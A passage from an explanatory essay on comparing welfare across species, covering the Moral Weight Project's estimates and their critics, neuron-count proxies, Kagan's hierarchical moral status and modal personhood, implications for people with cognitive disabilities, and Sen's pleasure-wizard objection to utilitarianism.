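*Welfare comparisons within and across species* attributes the difficulty of comparing welfare to the fact that individuals may differ both in what they experience and in how their experience affects what scientists measure, and the data cannot separate the two. If one of two injured animals limps more, it may be in more pain, or it may just show pain more. Scientists can get around this by assuming that similar animals have similar experiences, which is reasonable for two hens but much less so for a hen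 and a shrimp. *Welfare and moral weights* adds that such comparisons become vaguer the more two beings differ, and that there may be no exact ratio between the welfare of very different beings.

### How the Moral Weight Project made its estimates

The most detailed attempt to estimate these ratios is the Moral Weight Project of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises charities and donors. A team led by the philosopher Bob Fischer did the research between May 2021 and October 2022 and published estimates for 11 farmed species in January 2023.

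Rethink Priorities' *An Introduction to the Moral Weight Project* assumes that people ought to maximise expected welfare, that welfare consists entirely of experiences that feel good or bad, that a pleasure and a pain of equal intensity change welfare by equal amounts, and that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them (the unitarian view). Some individuals may still be capable of more welfare than others. The introduction compares them to buckets of water, which may hold different amounts even though a litre is the same in any bucket.

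Since nobody can measure the intensity of a feeling directly, the team looked for indirect signs. It started from theories that pleasure and pain evolved to signal how good or bad something is for an animal, let it compare unlike options, and help it learn. The team then listed more than 90 traits that might be connected with these functions. They include parental care, anxiety-like behaviour, trade-offs between competing needs, and reversal learning, the ability to stop responding to something that no longer brings a reward.

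For each trait in each species, reviewers searched the scientific literature and recorded one of five judgements, from "likely no" to "likely yes", with "unknown" in the middle. In one consistency check that Rethink Priorities describes, the team found that reviewers had leaned towards crediting honey bees with transitive inference (working out that A beats C because A beats B and B beats C) but against crediting pigs with it. The reviewers had held the two species to different standards, so the team applied the lower one to both and changed the pigs' score.

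Duffy, in *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, describes how the project turned these judgements into numbers:

1. The program draws a probability for each trait from the range that matches the reviewers' judgement. For "likely yes", it draws a number between 75% and 100%. It then decides at random, using that probability, whether the animal has the trait in this simulation.
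2. It adds up the traits the animal has. Traits that the team was most confident about count five times as much as the others.
3. It applies a formula to the total and divides the result by the score for a human, who is assumed to have every trait.
4. It repeats this 10,000 times for each species, under eight models that use different traits and formulas.

An animal's estimated welfare range depends heavily on the formula. If the animal has 60% of the traits, a model that counts them gives it a welfare range of 0.6, while one that cubes that proportion gives it 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.22.

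The team then adjusted the results for the possibility that some animals experience more in each second than humans do, using how fast a light must flash before it looks steady to an animal. The researcher Jason Schukraft had estimated a 70% chance that rates of experience differ in morally relevant ways, and a 40% chance that this visual measure roughly tracks those differences. Multiplying the two gives 28%, so the adjustment had only a modest effect. Finally, the team multiplied each range by the probability that the animal is sentient, and combined the eight models with a ninth based on neuron count, giving all nine equal weight.

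| Species | Median welfare range (human = 1) | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |

The upper end of the chicken's interval is more than 400 times the lower end, and the shrimp's interval runs from zero to more than a human's range. Much of the spread at the low end comes from a single model, which is based on neuron counts. Duffy found that removing it raised the 5th percentile for pigs from 0.005 to 0.199 but barely changed the median. The model has one-ninth of the weight and gives very low figures, so it alone accounts for the lowest 5% of the results.

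Utilitarians who maximise expected welfare need the mean estimate of a being's welfare range, not the median. The two are close for pigs, but Duffy gives shrimp a mean of 0.190 and a median of 0.029, because a small chance of a very large range raises the mean. Using the median would give shrimp less than a sixth of the weight that expected value requires. The figures already include the probability of sentience, so multiplying by it again would count that doubt twice.

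### From a welfare range to a decision

A welfare range describes only how well or badly an animal can fare. To judge a reform, a utilitarian also needs to know how far the reform moves the animal within that range. Rethink Priorities gives the example of hens moved from conventional cages to a cage-free system. It measures the benefit in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), a public health unit. Averting one DALY is worth one year of human life in full health.

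The example uses made-up figures. A human's welfare runs from −50 to +50, and a hen's range is 10% as wide, from −5 to +5. A caged hen's welfare is −2.5, half of the hen's minimum, and a cage-free hen's is −1.25, a quarter of the minimum.

- Gain for each hen: −1.25 − (−2.5) = **1.25 units**
- Value of a healthy human year: **50 units**
- Gain in human-year equivalents: 1.25 ÷ 50 = **0.025**

Moving 40 hens for a year would therefore do as much good as one extra year of healthy human life, or 0.025 healthy human years per hen. The project's introduction gives half this figure, 0.0125, for the same reform. The introduction follows the usual DALY convention that no human state is worse than death, so it treats a healthy human year as worth the full 100 units.

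The result depends on how a hen's range divides between positive and negative welfare, as well as on how wide the range is. If a hen's welfare could run from −9 to +1, her range would still be 10 units wide, but a quarter of the negative part would be 2.25 units, and the gain would rise to 0.045.

In the original example, the number of hens needed to match one human year varies widely across the project's range of chicken estimates. At the median of 0.332, each hen gains 0.083 human-year equivalents, so about 12 hens match one human year. At the 5th percentile it takes 2,000 hens, and at the 95th about five. A charity might fund the reform if it used the median and reject it if it used the low end.

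The figure of 0.332 compares how intense a chicken's and a person's feelings can be at a given moment. It does not compare whole lives, so it does not mean that three chickens are worth one person. Rethink Priorities gives the example of an animal with a welfare range of 0.5 that lives for 10 years, while a human lives for 80. The human has twice the animal's capacity for welfare at any moment, but 16 times as much over a lifetime. These ratios do not measure how much welfare either of them will actually have or how much a particular act would change it.

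For the conversion to DALYs, the project defines the "best" human state as the average welfare of an average person in full health, not the greatest joy a human can feel. It chose this lower benchmark because a DALY measures healthy years, and people spend few healthy years in a state of extreme joy.

### How much to trust the numbers

The scoring treats each trait as present or absent, although many traits come in degrees. Brobin (2026), in *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, points out that bonobos and shrimp can both count as "social" even though bonobos probably have much more complex social lives. He also argues that a longer list of, say, 5,000 narrow traits would probably include many more that only cognitively sophisticated animals have, which would widen the gap between species.

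Missing data have the opposite effect. Scientists have never looked for many of these traits in carp or shrimp, and the simulations score every unknown trait as absent, so an animal can have a low score because nobody has studied it. This may help explain why bees have a higher median score (0.071) than salmon (0.056). The team finds that ranking implausible too, but it didn't change the numbers because it had no principled way to correct them and the two ranges overlap heavily. On the other hand, journals rarely publish negative results, so the literature contains few findings that an animal lacks a trait.

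In a reply to Brobin, Fischer agreed with the criticisms and noted that fish and flies would score higher if scientists knew more about them, while measuring traits by degree would lower animals' scores. He called the models "toy models" and said that nobody should trust them on their own. The project assumed that species differ only where there is evidence that they do. Someone who assumes instead that a human's feelings are far more intense until shown otherwise could get much lower figures for animals from the same evidence.

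The scoring can also give very simple organisms surprisingly high scores. Grilo's *Effects on microorganisms are much larger than those on animals and plants* (2025) examines a model that uses 37 equally weighted traits linked to pleasure and pain. In this model, a judgement of "likely no" means a probability between 0 and 25%, or 12.5% on average. One such judgement alone gives an organism a welfare range of about 0.003 if it is sentient. An organism that scored "likely no" on all 37 traits would have an average range of 0.125, an eighth of a human's. Fischer replied that the team never meant the method for organisms that are extremely unlikely to be sentient. He acknowledged that it has no precise cut-off, so deciding where the method stops working is a matter of judgement.

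The ranking of species varies less across models than the numerical estimates do. Faunalytics' *The Moral Weight Project Explained* reports that pigs and chickens stayed near the top across the models. This is weaker evidence for the ranking than it would be if the models were independent, because most of them use the same table of traits, and a bias in the table would affect all of those.

The team revised its figures in its 2024 book, *Weighing Animal Welfare*, but kept the basic method, as Fischer explains in *New Open Access Book*. The mean fell from 0.484 to 0.44 for pigs, but rose from 0.326 to 0.40 for chickens, from 0.175 to 0.24 for carp and from 0.044 to 0.073 for black soldier flies. In his 2025 reply to Grilo, Fischer said that the team now endorses only the book's estimates. He is sceptical of even those as precise numbers, and recommends using them as rough orders of magnitude.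 He does defend the claim that many farmed animals can probably feel pains not much less intense than the worst human ones. The evidence supports this modest claim better than it supports any entry in the table, though the claim still depends on where one places the burden of proof.

Averaging over such large uncertainties also creates what philosophers call the two-envelopes problem. For example, a chicken's range might have a 50% chance of equalling a human's and a 50% chance of being a hundredth as large. If the human range is the fixed unit, the chicken's expected range is 0.505 of a human's. If the chicken range is the fixed unit, the human's expected range is 50.5 times a chicken's, which puts the chicken's at about 0.02 of a human's. The same beliefs therefore give answers that differ 25-fold. *Welfare and moral weights* recommends the human unit, which favours animals, because people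 know the value of welfare from their own experience. The Moral Weight Project also uses the human unit, setting the human range at 1.

### Counting neurons instead

A simpler method is to compare numbers of neurons. *Vertebrate neuron counts* (2023), a research document for the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, treats intelligence as a reasonable proxy for how much moral concern an animal merits, and the number of neurons as the best available proxy for intelligence. Neurons are easier to count than signs of anxiety in a fish are to verify, but counting them implies a much larger gap between humans and other animals. A chicken has about 0.26% as many neurons as a human, so its welfare range would be about 0.0026 of a human's, less than a hundredth of the Moral Weight Project's median.

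But the argument links neurons to intelligence, and a hedonist needs to show that they are linked to the intensity of feelings. Many neurons may be involved in tasks such as arithmetic or controlling movement and have little to do with pain. Neurons also differ in size, in how fast they fire and in how many connections they have. Rethink Priorities therefore recommends combining neuron counts with evidence about capacities that are relevant to welfare.

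Grilo proposes a compromise. He multiplies an animal's share of a human's neurons by the project's median estimate and takes the square root.

| Species | Neurons as a share of a human's | Moral Weight Project median | Grilo's compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.5% | 0.515 | 0.051 |
| Chickens | 0.26% | 0.332 | 0.029 |
| Bees | 0.001% | 0.071 | 0.0009 |
| Shrimp | 0.00009% | 0.031 | 0.0002 |

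In a later post, Grilo (2025), in *Total number of neurons and welfare of animal populations*, expresses the disagreement as a choice of one number, an exponent:

**welfare range = (share of a human's neurons)^exponent**

An exponent of 0 gives every animal the same range as a human, and an exponent of 1 makes the range proportional to the number of neurons. Grilo found that an exponent of 0.188 reproduces the estimates in Fischer's book fairly well, but his own best guess is 0.5. A chicken's range is about 0.33 of a human's with the first exponent and 0.05 with the second. Grilo thinks most farmed animals have lives worse than nothing. He estimated their combined suffering at 52 times humanity's total welfare with an exponent of 0.19, but only 2.5 times with 0.5. No experiment has shown which exponent is right, and the good fit of 0.188 isn't evidence for it, because it only summarises estimates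 that people made by another method.

### If pleasure and pain are not everything

The Moral Weight Project counts only feelings. People who think that knowledge, friendship or achievement is good in itself may expect this to understate what humans have at stake. Rethink Priorities' *Theories of Welfare and Welfare Range Estimates* tries to show that there is a limit to how much difference this could make, using an imaginary man called Tortured Tim, who is in extreme agony but still has friends, knowledge and other goods. The paper treats it as obvious that his life at that moment is going badly overall, and concludes that his other goods together cannot be worth more than his agony takes away.

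The estimate then grows in three steps. Let Tim's feelings run from −50 to +50, a range of 100.

1. His agony puts him at −50. If his other goods leave him below zero, they are worth less than 50, so his total range is less than 150.
2. Torture may destroy some of those goods, such as his ability to run his own life. If half of them survive, the full set could be worth up to 100, which raises the limit to 200.
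3. Some things may also be bad in themselves apart from how they feel, such as being violated. If these mirror the goods, they add another 100, which raises the limit to 300.

Counting goods and bads other than feelings could therefore make a human's range up to three times as large. If an animal had none of them, its range relative to a human's could fall by up to about two thirds, which would take a chicken's from 0.332 to about 0.11 and a pig's from 0.515 to about 0.17. A tenfold change has also been suggested as a more cautious limit.

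The argument depends mostly on the second step. If extreme agony destroyed 90% of a person's other goods, the remaining tenth could still be worth almost 50, and the full set almost 500. If the person's other bads could be equally large, a human's range could then be 11 times what it would be from feelings alone. Someone who thinks torture leaves a person with almost nothing that matters can agree that Tim's life is going badly and still reject the two-thirds estimate.

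In a reply to *Is RP's moral weights project too animal friendly*, Fischer said that people who reject the project's assumptions should not use its estimates as moral weights. Those who think feelings are one part of welfare can use the estimates as a starting point and adjust them.

### What the proxies imply for disabled people

The Moral Weight Project gives every human the same welfare range because Duffy's calculations assume that humans have every trait on the project's list. But the list includes reasoning abilities that some people with radical cognitive disabilities may lack. Applying the list to individuals instead of species would produce very different results depending on the formula.

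Take an invented list of 20 equally weighted traits, 10 connected with feeling and 10 with reasoning. A person has all the feeling traits and half the reasoning traits. The project used formulas of each of these kinds:

| Formula | Person's welfare range (typical adult = 1) |
|---|---|
| Count all the traits | 0.75 |
| Count all the traits and cube the result | 0.42 |
| Count only the feeling traits | 1 |
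| Divide feeling traits by reasoning traits | 2 |

The last formula assumes that thought weakens feeling, so a being with the same emotions and less reasoning feels them more intensely. The same person's welfare range can therefore be less than half a typical adult's under one formula and twice a typical adult's under another. Since the person's traits don't determine which formula is right, we can't use these numbers to learn how intensely the person feels.

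There are also good reasons not to apply the list to individual people. The project uses reasoning traits as rough evidence about species whose feelings are hard to observe. We have better evidence about a disabled person's feelings, including facial expressions, responses to pain relief and what family members have learned over many years. People also differ in how quickly they learn or draw inferences, and we don't conclude that the slower ones feel less pain from a broken leg. A disability that affects reasoning may not affect the processes behind pain.

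Counting neurons would raise the same difficulty, because it would give a smaller welfare range to someone whose condition had left them with fewer neurons, whatever those neurons did. In a report for the Moral Weight Project that Grilo quotes, the philosopher Adam Shriver found no straightforward evidence that differences in neuron counts "within or between species" reliably predict capacities that matter for welfare.

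Scoring unknown traits as absent would be especially risky here because people can have abilities that bedside tests miss, as the brain-recording study of unresponsive patients showed. A person who reacts little to an injury may feel less pain, or may feel just as much but be unable to show it. Using the lack of reaction to estimate the person's welfare range would assume that the first explanation is correct.

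These points also strengthen the case for animals. If poor reasoning is bad evidence of weak pain in humans, it is less convincing evidence of weak pain in pigs. It may still be some evidence about more distant species, since a shrimp differs from a human in much more than reasoning. But anyone who relies on reasoning traits would need to explain why they predict how intensely different species feel when they do not predict this between people.

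### Whether simpler minds feel pain as much or more

How much welfare a being is capable of depends partly on whether bad feelings add up. A human in agony might also feel shame, grief and fear of death. If these feelings add to the pain, a being with a richer emotional life can reach a worse state. But extreme pain may take up all of someone's attention, leaving none for shame. In that case, a being that can feel only pain could be as badly off, at its worst, as one that can feel many other things. Rethink Priorities leans towards this second possibility without ruling out the first. It thinks that humans may stand out more for the variety of their feelings than for their intensity, and that on a hedonist view variety widens the range of possible welfare only if feelings add up.

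The ability to think ahead can add dread or make pain easier to bear. Both effects concern how much someone suffers over time, so we can't tell from this ability whose worst moment is worse.

Višak (2022) argues that all beings with welfare have the same capacity for it, whatever their cognitive abilities. She describes the opposite view, that greater cognitive capacities bring a greater capacity for welfare, as dominant among philosophers. If she is right, a dog can be as well off as a human, and a person with a radical cognitive disability can be as well off as a professor. Her view avoids ranking lives by intelligence, but it makes it harder to say what someone gains from a new ability, since learning to read, for example, would not raise the highest level of welfare that person could reach.

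Alonso and Schuck-Paim, who study animal suffering, treat the intensity of feelings as the product of an evolutionary trade-off between their benefits and the energy, brain structure and development they require. Intense pain, for example, can force an animal to stop whatever else it is doing and escape. An animal with few competing needs might manage with only a few levels of pain, because it has fewer options to rank, but the highest level could still be intense.

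In the discussion of *Might intense agony be widespread*, one participant accepted this point but argued that evolutionary reasoning alone does not make intense pain the most likely assumption for simple sentient animals. Extreme states are only one way to make an animal respond urgently. If a faint pain were the strongest feeling a shrimp could have, it might still override everything else the shrimp was doing, and its escape would look the same as an escape from agony.

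## Whether equal welfare counts equally in everyone

Even a perfect measure of how much each being suffers would not tell us how much that suffering matters. Suppose a person and a mouse feel the same pain. On the unitarian view, which Singer holds, the two pains are equally bad. Brouwer and van der Deijl (2020), in *All Animals are Equal, but Some More than Others?*, quote his claim that pains of the same intensity and duration are equally bad, "whether felt by humans ...". On the hierarchical view, which Shelly Kagan defends, the person's pain is worse because the person has a higher moral status.

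Kagan's view gives beings unequal weights in the utilitarian sum, based on their moral status. Rethink Priorities' *Comparisons of Capacity for Welfare and Moral Status Across Species* calls welfare multiplied by such a weight "status-adjusted welfare".

### One pain in a person and a mouse

Suppose the pain lowers the person's welfare and the mouse's by 10 units each, and the person has a status of 1 and the mouse a status of 0.1. These numbers are invented, since Kagan does not say what a mouse's status is. If their welfare counts equally, someone who can relieve only one of them has no reason to prefer either. If welfare is weighted by status, the person's pain counts for 10 and the mouse's for 1, so it would take more than ten mice in the same pain to outweigh one person.

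| Case | Person's loss | Mouse's loss | Whom to help, equal weights | Whom to help, mouse's status 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same pain and no other effects | 10 | 10 | Either | Person (10 against 1) |
| The same pain, which also disrupts the person's day | 15 | 10 | Person | Person (15 against 1) |
| A slightly worse pain in the mouse | 10 | 12 | Mouse | Person (10 against 1.2) |

Kagan supports his view with a case in which a person and a mouse have equally painful toothaches. He finds it more important to relieve the person's. Lloyd (2021), in *Moral status, luck, and modal capacities*, agrees that the person should come first but denies that status is the reason. A toothache makes it hard to work, learn or enjoy the company of friends, and a mouse has no comparable activities to lose. The person therefore has more welfare at stake. This matches the second row of the table, where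 both views lead to the same conclusion.

To remove this difference, Lloyd imagines a person and a dog who stub their toes equally painfully. The person was doing nothing in particular, did not expect the pain, and forgets it as soon as it fades. Lloyd judges the two pains equally important, and would relieve the dog's first if it were slightly worse. Kagan agreed when Lloyd first described the case to him. He later leaned towards thinking that the human's pain counts for more, but was less sure of this than in the toothache case. We would expect this if some of his original confidence came from the other things a toothache spoils. The case doesn't refute him, because status might matter more as harms become more severe. Lloyd also suspects that people who still favour the human do so partly because they empathise more easily with beings like themselves.

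Unitarians need an argument too, because Singer's principle of equal consideration states their view without proving it. Jaquet, in *What's Wrong with Speciesism*, presents Kagan's objection to the principle as a dilemma about the phrase "like interests". If interests are alike when they affect welfare equally, the principle conflicts with some common beliefs, such as the belief that a guilty prisoner's misery matters less than the equal misery of an innocent one. If interests are alike only when they match in every morally relevant way, the principle leaves open whether species or intelligence is morally relevant.

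Singer chooses the first meaning and replies that utilitarians can justify punishing the guilty because punishment deters crime. Jaquet objects that this explains why we should punish the guilty, but not why their suffering would matter less. A utilitarian can deny that it matters less, as Bentham did when he called all punishment an evil in itself.

Jaquet instead argues that it is wrong to give equal interests unequal weight because of a merely biological difference, such as skin colour, body shape or species. This argument does not affect Kagan, who bases status on mental capacities. A utilitarian can reply to Kagan that mental capacities already affect the sum when they change how much a being gains or loses. If they do not change how bad a pain is for the one who feels it, it is unclear why they should make the pain matter more.

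### Why Kagan thinks that status comes in degrees

In *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, an overview of his book *How to Count Animals, more or less* (2019), Kagan argues for hierarchy from two premises: the features that make beings matter morally come in degrees, and beings with more of these features matter more unless something prevents this. Ouyang (2024), in *Intuition and Kagan's Hierarchicalism*, identifies the features as sentience and agency, which for Kagan means having preferences about how one's life goes. Kagan also argues that if animals had equal status, principles of fair distribution would demand too much of humans.

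Kagan calls the way people treat animals "a moral horror of unspeakable proportions", and does not intend any of this as a defence of farming. Low status weights are compatible with that judgement. If an animal with a status of 0.1 loses 100 units of welfare so that a diner can gain 2, the weighted loss of 10 is still five times the gain.

If greater capacities bring higher status, beings with greater capacities than ours would outrank us. Suppose visitors from another planet had ten times our status. One unit of pain in a visitor would then count as much as ten units in a human. On the unitarian view, the visitors would take priority only when they had more welfare at stake. That could still happen often if their welfare range were enormous, but a headache that hurt a visitor and a human equally would matter equally. Kagan thinks the possibility of superior beings is humbling but acceptable.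 This is at least consistent, since someone who ranks mice below humans for their lesser capacities has no obvious ground for denying that humans would rank below the visitors.

More awkwardly, Kagan's premises imply that ordinary adults differ slightly in status, because they differ in memory, foresight and self-control. To show how hard this implication is to avoid, Arneson imagines a theory that makes everyone over six feet tall a first-class citizen. If height is what matters, the theory's defenders have to explain why someone seven feet tall doesn't rank higher still.

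Kagan answers that moral rules must suit the people who have to follow them, an idea he calls practical realism. People could not reliably sort one another, or animals, into hundreds of ranks. He expects workable rules to have about half a dozen levels, with all ordinary adults on the same one. As an illustration, he suggests separate levels for great apes and dolphins, for dogs and pigs, for rabbits and cows, for fish and most birds, and for insects. People would usually assign an animal to a level by its species, but would make an exception for an animal with extraordinary abilities, such as a dog that could talk about its future plans.

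Ouyang objects that beings with sharper minds would need different rules. He imagines an alien who can distinguish more than 100,000 levels of status. The alien gives one man, Peter, a status of 1.1 and another, Luka, a status of 1. A doctor can save only one of them. The rest of Peter's life is worth 1 unit and the rest of Luka's is worth 1.05.

- By human rules, both men have a status of 1, so the doctor should save Luka (1.05 against 1).
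- By the alien's rules, Peter's life counts for 1.1 and Luka's for 1.05, so the doctor should save Peter.

Practical realism implies that both sets of rules are correct, which Ouyang finds implausible. A rule consequentialist, who judges acts by the rules that would have the best results, can reply that different agents may need different rules. An act utilitarian cannot give this reply, because the value of an outcome does not depend on who calculates it.

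### A range of 0.1 and a status of 0.1

Hierarchical views may also count the same limitation twice. Suppose an animal's simpler mind gives it a welfare range of 0.1, so that its worst agony is a tenth as bad for it as a human's worst agony is for a human. If its simpler mind also gives it a status of 0.1, its agony counts for 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of the human's. It would then take 100 such animals in agony to match one human, instead of ten. Delon made this objection in an online discussion of status-adjusted welfare. He accepts that a being's capacity for welfare can affect what we owe it, but thinks that using that capacity again to decide how much its interests count is double counting.

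The two numbers measure different things, so multiplying them is not a mistake in itself. One fact about an animal's mind could affect both, but a defender of hierarchy needs a separate reason for the second effect. The objection applies to at least part of Kagan's view because, as Brouwer and van der Deijl explain, he thinks both the capacity for welfare and the capacity for agency can help determine status.

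Kagan could avoid double counting by basing status on something that does not affect welfare, such as the ability to plan one's own life, considered apart from any benefit it brings. He would then have to explain why this ability makes a stubbed toe matter more without making it hurt more. A Kantian might say the ability deserves respect. That could be a reason not to override a person's decisions, but it is harder to see why it would make the person's pain matter more.

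Double counting also magnifies errors. If a being's status equalled its welfare range, multiplying the two would reduce the Moral Weight Project's median for chickens from 0.332 to about 0.11. The upper end of the interval for chickens would become almost 190,000 times the lower end.

### Human beings who could have been persons

A hierarchical view based only on actual capacities gives people with radical cognitive disabilities the same status as animals with similar capacities. Kagan tries to soften this result with an idea he introduced in a 2015 lecture, *What's Wrong with Speciesism*. According to *The Moral Significance of Animal Suffering*, a report of the lecture, he argued that most people don't really care about species, since nobody thinks Superman matters less for belonging to a different one. He suggested that they value being a person, by which he means a being who is self-conscious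 and at least minimally rational.

Some human beings are not persons in this sense, but Kagan holds that they could have been. He calls this property modal personhood ("modal" refers to possibility). Ouyang gives the example of Tom, who has a cognitive disability caused by a car accident. Tom would not have the disability without the accident, and for Kagan this can raise his status. Kagan extends the idea to people whose disability has a genetic cause, arguing that a small change in their genes would have let them become persons. A dog could have become a person only if the world had been very different, so it gains little or no status from this.

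Modal personhood raises a human being's status, but not necessarily to the level of other people's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Kagan as granting full equality, but *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics* accepts that people with the most severe cognitive disabilities count for less than others. Kagan adds that, because people are bad at judging such disabilities, the best practical rules might assign a lower status only in the most extreme and unmistakable cases.

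Suppose that someone's capacities alone would give them a status of 0.2, and that modal personhood raises it to 0.7. A pain of 10 units then counts for 7 instead of 2. On the unitarian view it counts for 10, so modal personhood restores only part of the weight lost under the hierarchical view.

It is also hard to see why an unrealised possibility should add any weight. DeGrazia (2016), in *Modal Personhood and Moral Status*, compares it to a missed field goal in American football. Fans regret a kick that hits the post more than one that misses widely, but both score nothing. Similarly, we might reasonably regret that an accident prevented someone from developing certain abilities without thinking that the near miss changes the person's moral status.

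Lloyd considers a defence of modal personhood based on luck. Without modal personhood, a single accident could take away most of someone's status, which seems unfair. He tests this defence with two children born poor. One child's parents lost a fortune on the stock market just before the birth, and the other's family has been poor for generations. The first child came closer to being rich, but that gives the child no stronger claim to help. Kagan treats good and bad luck differently. If a genetic fluke gave a dog the mind of a typical human, he would grant the dog full status and not reduce it because the dog was lucky. Lloyd agrees, but points out that the luck defence does not explain this verdict.

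In *On ‘Modal Personism’*, McMahan doubts that the view covers the people it is meant to protect. He argues that each of us is essentially a conscious mind, so nobody exists before their consciousness begins. In most people with the most severe cognitive disabilities, he says, whatever prevented them from becoming persons happened before they were conscious. On his theory of identity, which he admits is controversial, these people never had a chance to become persons.

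McMahan's other objection, which does not depend on that theory, is that if it matters that someone could have been a person, it should matter at least as much that someone still could become one. A late fetus might then have a higher status than an adult with a radical cognitive disability, which most people would reject. The same reasoning might also raise the status of some animals. McMahan imagines a genetic treatment that improves a dog's brain over several years until the dog is a person. DeGrazia argues that if such a treatment existed, every ordinary dog could have been a person. Dogs would then outrank any human being whose genes had ruled out personhood from the start, if such human beings exist.

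In the published version of the lecture (2016), Kagan himself wrote that he was not confident anyone could adequately defend the view. *Pessimism About Motivating Modal Personism* doubts that its supporters can offer more than an intuition that modal personhood matters. *Kagan on Speciesism and Modal Personism* defends what it takes to be the best version of the view, but raises further problems that it considers harder to solve. A utilitarian has another reason to doubt the view, because Tom's pain feels the same to him whether he nearly avoided the accident or never had a chance of avoiding it.

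### Giving every human being full status by other routes

To avoid ranking human beings, some philosophers base status on membership of a group. On one account, all humans have full status because they belong to a species whose members are normally capable of reason. A rational Martian would then have to respect a person with a radical cognitive disability as much as any other human. McMahan replies that this requires "moral alchemy", in which facts about what some individuals are like determine how others should be treated. Singer, in *Why Speciesism is Wrong* (2016), notes that natural law ethicists have long defended a view like this, and that it has attracted extensive criticism.

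Lloyd offers a counterexample in which gene editing divides humanity into two species that can't interbreed. By coincidence, every child in the next generation of one species has a severe cognitive disability, while only a few children in the other do. If the capacities typical of a species determine its members' status, children with the same disability have a lower status in the first species than in the second. Defenders of this account can reply that a species norm is not an average and would still hold even if no living member met it, but they then have to explain what does determine the norm.

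Scanlon's tie of birth, which resembles Whewell's "universal tie of humanity", has a narrower reach, because it gives only other humans a reason to treat a person as an equal. McMahan argues that species membership is too weak a bond to create such duties. People may take pride in their nation, he says, but hardly anyone's sense of identity depends on being human rather than a rabbit. *Slandering Speciesism* argues instead that species is our primary category of self-identification and that our shared nature binds us to other humans. Even if this correctly describes how people feel, it does not show that they are right to give outsiders' interests less weight, as Mill pointed out to Whewell.

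Eva Kittay bases a person's claims on social relations, above all on being some mother's child. Parents who care for a child with a severe cognitive disability treat the child as fully worthy of care, and she thinks the rest of society should too. A calf is also some mother's child, so her argument depends on the meaning that human societies give to the relationship. Philosophers who base moral status on individual capacities can accept part of this. McMahan appears to hold that relatives have special duties to the person, which outsiders should respect but do not share. On this view, others grant the person full moral status out of respect for the relatives. Critics object that this protection is weakest for someone whose relatives have died or abandoned them.

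Scanlon's trustees and Francis and Silvers's "mental prostheses" both give a person moral status through a proxy. The Stanford Encyclopedia warns that, in practice, even devoted carers may find it hard to distinguish the person's interests from their own attitudes. It proposes a strong presumption that every human being has full status, because people tend to underestimate those with cognitive disabilities and the consequences of a mistake are terrible. Treating people as members of the community can also help them communicate and develop in ways they otherwise would not. The presumption still leaves out anyone who cannot respond socially at all, and better tests might one day undermine it.

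Curtis and Vehmas hold that all humans are equal and that humans are superior to other animals, and they consider this conviction firmer than any argument against it. Unitarians accept human equality but reject human superiority. Kagan accepts that most humans are superior to other animals, but not that all humans are equal. McMahan and Singer both hold that even a firm conviction is open to criticism. Ouyang argues that powerful groups tend to mistake arrangements that benefit them for just ones, and that animals, unlike oppressed humans, cannot organise to correct the mistake. This explanation casts doubt on the belief in human superiority, but not on the equality of people with cognitive disabilities, who have also suffered from the judgements of the more powerful.

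### What a utilitarian can adopt

If welfare is weighted by status and the weights differ, the right act can be one that produces less total welfare, as when the person in the earlier table gets help before a mouse in worse pain. Someone who maximises the weighted sum still judges acts by their outcomes, and Arneson is willing to call one such theory a kind of utilitarianism. But such theories give up both the equal consideration of interests and the claim that the right act produces the most welfare. Views that appeal to modal personhood or species norms give up the same two things if they are meant to make a person's pain count for more in itself.

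The tie of birth departs further from utilitarianism if it binds only humans. A human and a Martian who knew all the same facts would then reach different totals for the same act, while a utilitarian total is supposed to be the same whoever calculates it. A utilitarian can still recommend that people give special care to their own families, since this often produces more welfare than trying to care equally for everyone.

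Other proposals fit easily once we treat them as claims about welfare or good policy. The relationships Kittay emphasizes affect how well a disabled person's life goes, and relatives' grief is itself a loss. A trustee can help find out what a person wants, but having a trustee doesn't make the person's pain count for more. The presumption of full status can be a rule for decisions that people often get wrong. Suppose assessors judge that 20 people could not benefit from communication lessons, and are wrong about one of them. Cancelling the lessons saves 1 unit of effort per person, or 20 in all, but the misjudged person loses 50. The result is a net loss of 30 units, even though the assessors are right 95% of the time. These figures are invented, and cancelling could be the better policy if mistakes did less harm.

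A utilitarian can also treat the conviction that all humans are equal as evidence for equal status weights, but cannot use it to overrule the total once the weights are settled. Equal weights do not guarantee equal treatment. If a toothache disrupts more valuable activities for one person than for another, a utilitarian should relieve the first person's toothache, even if the second has less to lose only because of a disability. Lloyd finds this much easier to accept than the claim that a disabled person's interests matter less even when they are equally strong. He suggests that unitarians who dislike this result could ignore differences in welfare below a certain size. An act utilitarian cannot do this, because even a small difference can determine which act produces the most welfare.

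## Dividing resources when some benefit less than others

A utilitarian with a fixed budget gives each unit to whoever would gain the most welfare from it. Someone whose disability reduces what they gain from money can therefore end up with less money. The economist Amartya Sen based a well-known objection to utilitarianism on this point. The usual solution is to give extra weight to people who are badly off, but this creates problems when animals are also counted.

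### Why the largest total requires equal marginal benefits

*Equality of What?* (Sen 1979) begins with a cake to divide among several people. Everyone gains from each extra slice, but less than from the slice before. Economists call the gain from one more unit its marginal benefit. If one more slice would add 3 units to Ann's welfare and losing one would cost Ben 2, moving a slice from Ben to Ann raises the total by 1. Such transfers keep raising the total until Ann's gain from another slice no longer exceeds Ben's loss. The total is therefore greatest when marginal benefits are equal, however much welfare each person has.

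If everyone got the same welfare from the same amount of cake, equalizing marginal benefits would also give everyone equal slices and equal welfare. Sen calls this equality "egalitarianism by serendipity" because it depends on people being alike, and people often differ.

### The disabled person and the pleasure-wizard

In Sen's example, a disabled person gets half as much welfare from any given income as a "pleasure-wizard", someone unusually good at turning income into welfare. Sen gives no formula, but a simple one illustrates the example. Suppose the two have 100 units of income to share, and the disabled person gets √a units of welfare from an income of *a*, while the wizard gets 2√b from an income of *b*.

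1. The disabled person's marginal benefit is 1/(2√a), and the wizard's is 1/√b.
2. These are equal when √b = 2√a, which means that b = 4a.
3. Since a + b = 100, the disabled person gets **20** and the wizard gets **80**.

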